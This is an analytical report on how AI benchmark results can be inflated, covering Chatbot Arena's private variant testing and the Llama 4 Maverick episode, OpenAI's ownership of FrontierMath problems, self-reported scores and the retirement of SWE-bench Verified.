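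Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human voters, so the result is not evidence about Chatbot Arena itself. Arena is right about the number, because nobody measured a 112% gain on the leaderboard. But Arena's own researchers built Arena-Hard from users' requests, and its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with the real leaderboard, so it is reasonable to expect some of the improvement to carry over. How much is unclear, because a test that ranks existing models correctly can still overstate the progress of a model trained on material similar to the test's.

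### Arena's reply

Arena, then called LMArena, answered the study in detail in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It thanked the researchers for their suggestions but called several of their claims incorrect.

The study describes private testing of multiple variants as an unstated policy. LMArena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Both claims are partly right. LMSYS (2024), the academic group that started Chatbot Arena, published a policy that let developers test models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw. The programmer Willison (2024) quoted part of it on a blog that April, a year before the dispute. But the policy referred throughout to testing "an unreleased model" and did not say that a company could test many variants of one model at the same time. LMArena promised in its reply to state this explicitly.

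LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said any provider could submit as many variants as it liked, capacity permitting, and that big labs submit more because they develop more. It pointed out that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This comparison leaves out Meta and Google, which the study had identified as the heaviest users of private testing. At least four of Cohere's tests were also experiments for the study, and Cohere had never tested a private variant before. The written rules don't mention that providers can submit as many variants as they like, so this right is most useful to companies that talk to LMArena regularly. Still, the study did not show that LMArena had turned anyone away.

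The two sides used different definitions of open models. According to LMArena, the study reported a share of 8.8% for open-source models, while LMArena's own statistics showed 40.9% for open models. LMArena's figure includes open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which the researchers count separately because their licences are more restrictive than those of open-source software.

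LMArena explained the unequal exposure by saying that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. It also shows new models more often so that their ratings settle sooner. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published a month later, a new model had five times the normal weight in the draw until it had 3,000 votes, and a top-ten model had three times. These weights could explain why GPT-4.5 appeared in a third of the battles when it was one day old. They don't obviously explain the gap between Google's enigma and Reka's entry, since both were unreleased models under test.

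LMArena said that the identical copies' scores did not really differ because their margins of error overlapped. This is true, but the researchers' point is that a company that sees both scores can publish the higher one and benefit even when the difference is not real.

The largest disagreement was about how many points private testing adds. LMArena rejected a claim that it could add 100 points or more, because the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread between variants in their simulation. A summary in the study still gives about 100 points for ten variants, while the full account gives about 50 points for 20. By the calculation above, the first figure would need a standard deviation of 65 points between variants, and the second about 27. Nobody has published evidence that a real company's variants differ by that much, so LMArena was right to object.

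LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone would produce a similar gain, since the best of 50 identical copies with 3,000 votes each would have a lead of about 14 points. The study's appendix puts this lead at nearly 18 points because it uses an approximation that overestimates it. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about the effect of luck, and disagree mainly about what happens when the variants differ.

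### What fresh votes can and can't remove

LMArena argued that private testing hardly matters in the long run, because new votes keep arriving after a model's release and selection bias "quickly goes to zero". This is right in principle for bias that comes from luck, because a variant that happened to get generous voters in its private test can't be expected to get them again.

How quickly the luck disappears depends on whether Arena keeps counting the earlier votes. In the example above, the best of 27 variants had gained 8 points by luck after 3,000 votes. If those votes still count, 2,000 new votes reduce the 8 points only to about 5, and about 21,000 reduce them to one. If Arena counted only the votes cast after release, the 8 points would disappear at once. Arena has occasionally recalculated a score from later votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 Arena restricted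 the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason.

Fresh votes do not remove the other 12 points, which come from a real preference among Arena's voters. New voters with the same tastes will show the same preference, and more votes will confirm it more firmly.

LMArena argues that such a gain is deserved. It wrote that any non-trivial boost "has to come from substantial model improvements", and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But a variant can win votes on Arena either by giving more accurate and useful answers, which would help users everywhere, or by suiting the habits of Arena voters, who see two answers side by side and may reward length, neat formatting or a cheerful tone. Telling these apart requires an outside comparison, such as a vote among different people or a test with known answers.

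LMArena has also argued that nobody can prepare for its test, because about 70% of each month's requests are new, making it "impossible" for a model to predict what it will face. The requests Cohere received were more repetitive than this figure suggests. On average, a fifth of each month's requests were duplicates, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Private testing also lets a developer learn directly what voters like, even without knowing what they will ask next.

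This advantage is legitimate if the company releases the variant it tested, its competitors know they can also test variants, and readers understand that the rating measures what Arena's voters like. Choosing between variants is then ordinary product development. The rating becomes misleading if a buyer takes it as a measure of general ability, or if only some companies knew they could test variants. The problem is worst when the company releases a different variant from the one it tested.

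### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta did something very close to this in April 2025, when it announced its Llama 4 models. The announcement, which Willison quotes, advertised that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. This put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But Meta released a different version for download, and users soon noticed that it lacked the lively, emoji-filled style of the answers on Arena.

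LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". In the same statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to add the public version to the ranking. Tsai notes in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* that the public version came 32nd. It ranked below models that had been out for months, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

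Luck can't explain a fall of 30 places. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical copies would lead by only about 13 points. Voters preferred the experimental version, and more votes would have left it near the top. Part of its appeal was presentation. Arena's style control option estimates how much length and formatting influence votes and removes that effect from the ratings. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long context tasks* reports that the experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth with style control on. That was still far above the public version. Either the correction missed much of what voters liked, such as the tone, or the experimental version also gave better answers.

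Meta had been partly open about the model, calling it experimental. LMArena was also partly responsible, because it ranked the model even though its policy since 2024 had limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. A few weeks later, in its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, LMArena wrote that it had "always" published results only for publicly available models.

### Arena's rules in late 2026

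LMArena rewrote its policy in May 2025 to state openly that companies could test multiple variants before release. If a company had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. It also promised to publish, from June, a list of retired models and, from July, all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce it.

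In September 2025 Arena replaced the provisional label with a "preliminary" one. It now applies to every model that a company tested anonymously and then released, even if the company tested only one variant. The rule is stricter than before in this respect, but Arena now removes the label after "enough" fresh votes and no longer gives a number.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, contains the rule that responds most directly to the Maverick case. A company can have an unreleased model ranked if it publicly promises to release the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released version will be identical. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. A company that broke the rule would still have had publicity on launch day, when a high rank is most valuable. The policy doesn't specify how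 Arena checks that the two versions match.

The same policy let companies choose a system prompt for public models under test. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, and it can change the model's tone and formatting without retraining. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which was in force in late October 2026, neither includes this permission nor forbids the practice.

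Companies can still test as many model variants as Arena has room for, see the results in private and withdraw any model before its release. Arena doesn't publish how many variants a company tried. At least 20% of battles must be between public models only, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which tracks Arena's announcements, lists no change to these rules between early November and 3 December 2026.

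The study had asked Arena to ban withdrawals, publish every variant's score and cap the number of variants per company. Arena did none of these. It now charges its evaluation customers by usage, so a cap could cost it money. A cap of ten variants would also only reduce the gain from picking the best one to 15 points, from 20 points with 27 variants, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points. Publishing the number of variants would be easy and would let readers roughly correct the scores themselves. Arena could also adopt a statistical safeguard such as the Ladder algorithm, which limits what entrants learn from repeated scores.

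Private tests are common enough for selective publication to matter. In the spring of 2025, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 private tests and just over 400 public models. The current policy lets a test end after 1,000 votes, although Arena says most run longer. At that point, a rating has a standard error of 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would, on average, score 22 points too high through luck alone. Arena now shows the range of ranks each model could hold, given the margins of error. But those margins are calculated as if each score came from a single attempt, so the range is too favourable to a model that its developer picked from 27.

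Outsiders also lost a way to check the leaderboard in April 2026, when the policy was changed to promise only "a fraction of the data" instead of all the votes. Neither version promises the scores of variants that companies withdrew, and without those scores outsiders cannot work out how much a company gained by choosing which variants to publish.

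## When an entrant pays for the test and sees the questions

Meta tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena but did not own the test. OpenAI paid for and owned the several hundred unpublished mathematics problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, and it could read most of the solutions. Rival companies had no such access, though their models took the same test.

Epoch AI built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. The answer is usually a large whole number or a complicated formula, so a computer can check it and a model has almost no chance of guessing it. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, no model could solve more than about 2% of the problems. Nobody had published the problems, so a high score should not have come from training on them.

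### How OpenAI's role came out

The November paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch AI posted a new version of its paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that a new footnote thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The footnote did not say that OpenAI owned the problems or had seen the solutions.

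The rest came out in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch AI complained on a web forum that the mathematicians had not known about the link. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and according to the complaint, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Other critics argued that some of the mathematicians would have refused to help an AI company build better models, and that people accept less money from a non-profit than they would from OpenAI.

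Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the statements and solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, which would include a rival or an outside auditor. Nat Friedman, who also backs Artificial Analysis, had paid for a pilot version of the benchmark.

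Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, so OpenAI, an entrant, decided when readers would learn that it had paid for the test. Epoch AI could have delayed the November announcement until it had permission. The contract didn't stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI told some of them, without naming the company, but didn't tell many others.

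Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for the right to be open, especially with the mathematicians. According to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025), Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had made only "a verbal agreement" not to train on the problems. Several people urged Epoch AI to get it in writing. One contributor doubted that a written agreement would help much, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept its word, and a company can train on a test without noticing. A written agreement would at least have given Epoch AI clearer grounds to sue.

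OpenAI did not answer Meyer's question about whether it had used the problems to train o3, but one of its researchers, Nat McAleese, denied on Twitter that the company had relied on the benchmark in any way while developing o3 or its predecessor, o1. His denial is broader than the verbal promise, which covered only training. OpenAI has published nothing that would let outsiders check the denial. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set. In his apology, Besiroglu had presented that set as an existing safeguard, though Epoch AI was still writing its problems.

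### Why o3 scored 25% in December and 10% in April

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own result two days later. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that o3 solved about 10% of the problems, while the smaller o4-mini solved between 15% and 19%. The fall from 25% to 10% is about four times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two tests used different problems, different amounts of computation and different models.

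Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 failed the other 110, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 16%. The change of problems can therefore explain at most about ten points of the 15-point gap, unless Epoch AI also replaced many of the old problems.

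Differences in computation could explain more of the gap. *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* (Maity) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". In such settings, the model does far more computation on each problem than usual. BusinessGhana points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched the score that Epoch AI later found. If o3 got that lower score with ordinary computation, the extra computation would explain most of the gap.

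Later experiments suggest that extra effort does not always help this much. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29% when it could write ten times as much text per problem. Over 32 attempts, it solved 46% of the problems at least once, but a company could only get a score of 46% this way if the model could pick out its correct answers. However, GPT-5 is a different model, and it ran with Epoch AI's software rather than OpenAI's.

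The software used to run a model can change its score a great deal. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model, solved over 32% of FrontierMath when told to use a programming tool. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that it solved 11% with Epoch AI's own scaffold. Both figures are for the model's high-effort setting, so a gap as large as o3's can appear without a switch to a weaker model. The figures don't rule out an advantage from access, because OpenAI ran its own test on problems it owned.

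The o3 model had also changed. OpenAI staff said they had made the released version cheaper and more generally useful. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), from ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a test of abstract puzzles, adds that OpenAI confirmed the December and released versions were different models and that the December level of computing was no longer available. On ARC Prize's puzzles, which OpenAI did not own, the December version had scored 76%, or 88% with no limit on computing. The released version scored 53% at medium effort and returned too few answers to count at high effort.

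This supports OpenAI's account, since o3's score also fell sharply on a test that somebody else controlled. But OpenAI said that it had trained the December version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and had not directly trained the released version on it, so familiarity with the puzzles may also have contributed to that fall.

These differences could all have arisen without any misuse of FrontierMath. Heavy training on the solutions would probably have produced a score far above 25%. The benchmark was also only six weeks old when OpenAI announced o3, although OpenAI may have received some problems earlier. The critics have a better case against how OpenAI presented the result. Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of the AI industry's claims, told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI had deliberately made itself look closer to human-level AI than it was. OpenAI's chart compared o3's score of 25.2%,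 which took an extreme amount of computing, with 2% for earlier models, which had probably used much less.

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a holdout score for the December version. Its April test could not substitute for that score because OpenAI had released a different model by then.

### How access helps without training on the answers

A company that keeps its promise not to train on a test can still use it to choose among versions of a model. As on Chatbot Arena, part of the gain is luck. If ten versions can each solve 40% of such problems, the highest score among them on a set of 240 will be up to about 5 percentage points too high. The company also learns which version is really better at this kind of problem. With the problems and solutions in-house, it can run this comparison every day on small experimental models, while a rival has to ask Epoch AI for a score.

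An entrant that has seen the questions can also adjust the prompt, the tools and the time limit to suit them. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models on FrontierMath and found that ChatGPT Agent had solved 14 problems that no other model had. It was the only model that could search the web, and some FrontierMath problems depend on adapting obscure results. OpenAI had run those attempts and Epoch AI had graded them. Anyone who had read the problems would have known that web search was likely to help, though nothing suggests that OpenAI added it because of FrontierMath.

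A company that knows which branches of mathematics the test covers and which methods the solutions use can also buy or generate similar problems and train its model on them. The model would get better at these topics, so part of the gain would be real, but the score would still overstate how good the model is at the rest of mathematics. Competitors without this knowledge would have had to guess what to practise.

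McAleese's denial rules out all of this for o1 and o3 but does not cover later models. According to the website for Epoch AI's 2025 meeting of FrontierMath contributors, OpenAI had access to the problems "for evaluations". A company could reasonably take that to include evaluating models it is still developing.

### What a holdout set can detect

If access gives a company an advantage, its models should do better on the problems it has seen than on those it hasn't. For a model with accuracy p, n unseen problems and m seen ones, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of:

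√(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m))

With accuracy of 40%, the planned 50 unseen problems and about 240 seen ones, the standard error of the gap in accuracy is √(0.24 × 0.0242), or about 8 points. By the usual 95% standard, only a gap of about 15 points or more would be statistically significant. The test would miss a true advantage of 15 points about half the time, and would detect a 5-point advantage only about one time in ten. If there were no advantage, chance would still produce a gap of 15 points or more, in either direction, about one time in 20.

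Holding out half of the 290 problems would lower the threshold only from 15 points to 11. Epoch AI would need about 740 problems in each half to lower it to 5 points, or five times as many in total as it has now.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how the problems were actually divided in early 2026 and how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored. Tiers 1–3 are the original problems. Tier 4 is a later set of research-level problems, which OpenAI also commissioned.

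| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Statements OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro where OpenAI has the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro on held-out problems | 42% | 55% |

Epoch AI says that neither gap is statistically significant. On Tiers 1–3 the gap is 10 points with a margin of error of about 15, so the result is consistent with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage and doesn't show that access made no difference. If the 10-point gap were real, it would have raised GPT-5.4 Pro's overall score by about 8 points.

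On Tier 4 the model did much better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. Its predecessor had shown the same pattern, solving five of the 28 seen problems and ten of the 20 unseen ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That is correct, but the unseen problems are probably easier for AI, which could hide an advantage from access. If the two groups were equally hard, chance would produce so large a gap, in either direction, only about 3% of the time, and seeing the solutions is unlikely to make a model worse.

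Epoch AI could check this with the scores of other companies' models. Google and Anthropic had access to neither group of problems, so any gap between their models' scores on the two groups would mostly reflect difficulty, and Epoch AI could subtract it from the gap for OpenAI's models. The method should work fairly well because different models tend to solve the same problems. Of the 165 problems that any model had solved by October 2025, 140 were solved in at least two of the six groups of runs that Epoch AI compared. But when Epoch AI announced the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 results, it reported separate scores for the two groups of problems only for OpenAI's models.

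The holdout for Tiers 1–3 has another weakness, which more problems would not fix. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems, including the 53 whose solutions it lacks, so it knows their topics and could have its own mathematicians solve them. Any benefit from this would raise scores on both groups equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged. The Tier 4 holdout avoids this weakness because OpenAI received neither the statements nor the solutions of those 20 problems. But with so few problems, an advantage would have to reach about 28 points to be detectable.

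Testing a model on its developer's servers also exposes the statements to the developer, because they have to be sent there. Epoch AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security, which is possible only when the developer lets others run its model.

### Epoch AI's terms since 2025

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to make that information public. It has largely done so. The website for the 2025 contributors' meeting, where mathematicians finished the Tier 4 problems, disclosed that OpenAI was the funder and could see everything except a held-out portion.

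Epoch AI now often reports a new score alongside the split between problems OpenAI has and those it doesn't, information readers could not get in November 2024. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro took first place on Tier 4, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* said that the lead was not statistically significant, that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems, and that GPT-5 Pro had solved eight problems over two runs, five of which OpenAI did not have.

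OpenAI's access to the questions has changed much less than the disclosure of that access. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath with 338 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the old ones. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI still has "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark". That page gives no numbers and refers readers to a separate conflict of interest statement for details. The project's main page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, states, "This project is supported by OpenAI."

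Elon Musk's company xAI also paid Epoch AI, in July 2025, to test its Grok 4 model, and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. Grok 4 solved 2% of Tier 4, partly because eight of the 48 attempts hit network errors, and Epoch AI published the score. One unflattering result does not prove that payment never matters. But xAI paid for a test run, whereas OpenAI's contract gave it the problems, most of the solutions and control over when Epoch AI could name the company.

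In 2026 Epoch AI also introduced a public benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. Every company can read the problems, and no solution to any of them was known as of August 2026, so there was no answer key for a funder to see. Epoch AI expects solutions to enter training data eventually. It can then compare models on only the problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

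## Companies that test their own models

A company that announces a new model often runs the tests itself, and it may have written some of them. It chooses the settings and which rival models to show, and it can leave out any result it dislikes. Epoch AI, by contrast, could publish a FrontierMath score that OpenAI did not like.

### The choices behind a self-reported score

The wording of the prompt now matters less than one might expect. Epoch AI found that four common programs for running GPQA Diamond each used a different prompt, with temperatures between 0 and 1. Across these settings, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80%. But the test has only 198 questions, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much, so the differences were not statistically significant. A company can still benefit from this noise by publishing the best of several runs.

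On tasks with many steps, the scaffold matters far more. Epoch AI found that changing it moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Differences used to be larger. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved from 2.7% to 28.3% of an easier version of the test, depending on the scaffold. A developer can fit the scaffold to its own model and give a rival's model a generic one.

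The company also decides how long the model may work on each problem. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), which describes an OpenAI biology benchmark, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3.7% of the problems with reasoning switched off and 28.7% at the highest setting. A company could therefore make its model look far better than its rivals on a chart by giving it more time. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's safety report for that model, shows a curve across effort levels instead of a single score, which makes such an advantage harder to hide.

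A company that tests a rival's model must also choose how to access it. Many firms host open-weight models, and their results can differ widely. Citing Epoch AI's data, The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests, and Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on another test between its own interface and the standard one. Testing a rival through a poor host or interface could therefore give a company's own model a large lead, even by accident.

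Companies don't always run the whole test. OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for several models because it could not get the others to run. Anthropic compared OpenAI's scores on those 477 tasks with its own on all 500, and disclosed the difference in the notes to *Claude Opus 4.1*. A model that solved 75% of the 477 tasks would score between 71.6% and 76.2% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI calculates in *SWE-bench Verified* that leaving out 16 awkward tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

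Errors in the test set-up can do more damage. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, but its test environment apparently still contained the projects' later history, including the fixes, which the model had looked up. An outside programmer discovered this after the score had attracted wide attention.

### Self-reported scores against independent ones

Epoch AI compared published GPQA scores with its own, using the best model it had tested from each of eight companies. It checked whether each published score differed from its own by more than its standard error could explain.

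| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the eight differences was statistically significant. Epoch AI also found no sign that companies had let a model answer each question many times and submitted the most common answer, which can raise a score.

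The test could only have caught large exaggerations. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a company could overstate its score by 3 points and still pass. The standard errors are also larger than this comparison needs. They are about the size expected from chance in the selection of the 198 questions, but the companies and Epoch AI used the same questions, so much of that chance variation should cancel out.

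Mistral's score came from a third party that the company endorsed. Of the seven scores that companies reported for their own models, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight. Even if the difference is real, the companies may just be better at running their own models.

Using only one model per company also left out the clearest exception, Anthropic's October 2024 score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was ten points above Epoch AI's and would have failed the same test by a wide margin. The results suggest that large exaggerations on GPQA Diamond are uncommon, but they provide little evidence about tests with scaffolds, where a developer has many more choices.

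The gaps are larger on SWE-bench Verified. The blog gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch AI's tests, compared with the 76.3% that OpenAI reported. OpenAI's figure could still be correct. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI improved its own scaffold and test environment in February 2026, so its earlier results had understated what the models could do.

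Epoch AI distinguishes between comparing models, for which a standard scaffold is usually enough, and finding out the most that a model can do, which requires the best available tools. Developers mostly have reason to show scores of the second kind, which readers then use to compare models. The SWE-bench team sometimes runs all the models with one simple scaffold. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed one such run because the results were not self-reported by the labs.

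### How OpenAI made and abandoned SWE-bench Verified

For about 18 months, leading developers measured their coding models on a test that one of them had helped make. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code, and has to write a fix. The fix must pass the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own solution, which the model isn't shown, without breaking anything that worked before.

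OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks dangerous abilities in its models, including the ability to act autonomously. But some tasks were nearly impossible, such as one that required a warning message whose exact wording wasn't in the bug report. Such tasks made models look less capable, and therefore safer, than they were.

In August 2024 OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. They had hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one, and discarded any task in which even one reviewer found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI argued that the new test was fairer, not just easier, because scores had also risen among tasks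 of similar difficulty.

OpenAI had revised the test in a way that doubled its own model's score, but the revision also helped its rivals. OpenAI published the reviewers' labels so that others could check them, and warned that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training because the code was public.

Despite the warning, the score became a standard part of model launches. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) describes sales presentations and press reports that used it as evidence that a model was ready for business use. Even a perfectly accurate score would not have shown that. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. Unlike human programmers, the models had no chance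 to revise their work after feedback.

OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes much of the remaining shortfall to flaws in the benchmark. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of these tasks had tests that required unstated details or checked for unrequested features. The percentage applies only to the reviewed tasks, which were chosen because o3 struggled with them. The roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, though the 362 unreviewed tasks may also contain flaws.

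The second reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task, to test whether they had memorized it. All three reproduced some of the original fixes. For one task, Gemini did so from the task's identification number alone. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized, so readers can't tell which model's score gained the most.

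Later results fit this explanation. By September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% on *SWE-bench Verified*. If Vals AI used all 500 tasks with unchanged tests, the model failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible. Memory would explain how a model could meet requirements that the task never stated, but newer models may also have become better at guessing what a project's programmers would want.

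Some people suspected a commercial motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed out that a contaminated test can inflate the scores of a company's rivals, especially the makers of open models. Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, responded to the withdrawal on Hacker News by congratulating Anthropic on reaching 93.9% and saying that anyone below that still had room to improve. But OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model, because the company first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible.

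OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers then examined each flagged task.

Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese commentary, accused OpenAI of discarding the test just after losing the lead to Elon Musk's Grok 4.5. The engineers' part of the audit alone involved 1,430 reviews, so OpenAI had probably started the audit before it lost the lead, though it could still choose when to announce the result.

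To test the suspicion, outsiders would need to know which tasks OpenAI judged broken. They could then remove those tasks and score every model again. If OpenAI's models rose in the ranking, the broken tasks had been lowering their rank, and OpenAI had gained from the withdrawal. But Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, although it had done so in 2024.

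### Whether the maker's own model wins

A company that writes a benchmark might be expected to come first on it. Three recent cases had different results.

OpenAI released GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 computational biology problems, in June 2026, and its own models led on it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems and a more powerful version solved 31.5%, while the best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 16.0%. The lead is too large to be due to chance.

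OpenAI had expected GeneBench-Pro to be biased against its own models. According to *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), the company used those models to make the problems harder during development, which should have left more problems that they fail. This argument is reasonable, but the same process could also have helped OpenAI's models. The developers ran AI models on the drafts, studied where the models went wrong and corrected unclear instructions. If most of the models they used were GPT models, the final wording may suit GPT models best.

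Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems, and computer code grades the answers, so no AI judge can favour anyone. OpenAI also gave 50 problems to Artificial Analysis, which can use them to check whether OpenAI tested its rivals fairly. However, Artificial Analysis can't use them as a holdout set to test OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI wrote them.

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on office and professional tasks. Experts compared the models' work with that of human professionals without knowing which was which. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5. It also said that OpenAI had improved an experimental version of GPT-5's results on GDPval by training it for that purpose. OpenAI had all 1,320 tasks, while its rivals could practise only on the 220 it had published.

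Of the companies covered here, Cognition did worst on its own test, FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test from October 2026. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and builds its own models. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists results for eight models, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 45.5% and Cognition's SWE-2 sixth at 23.9%.

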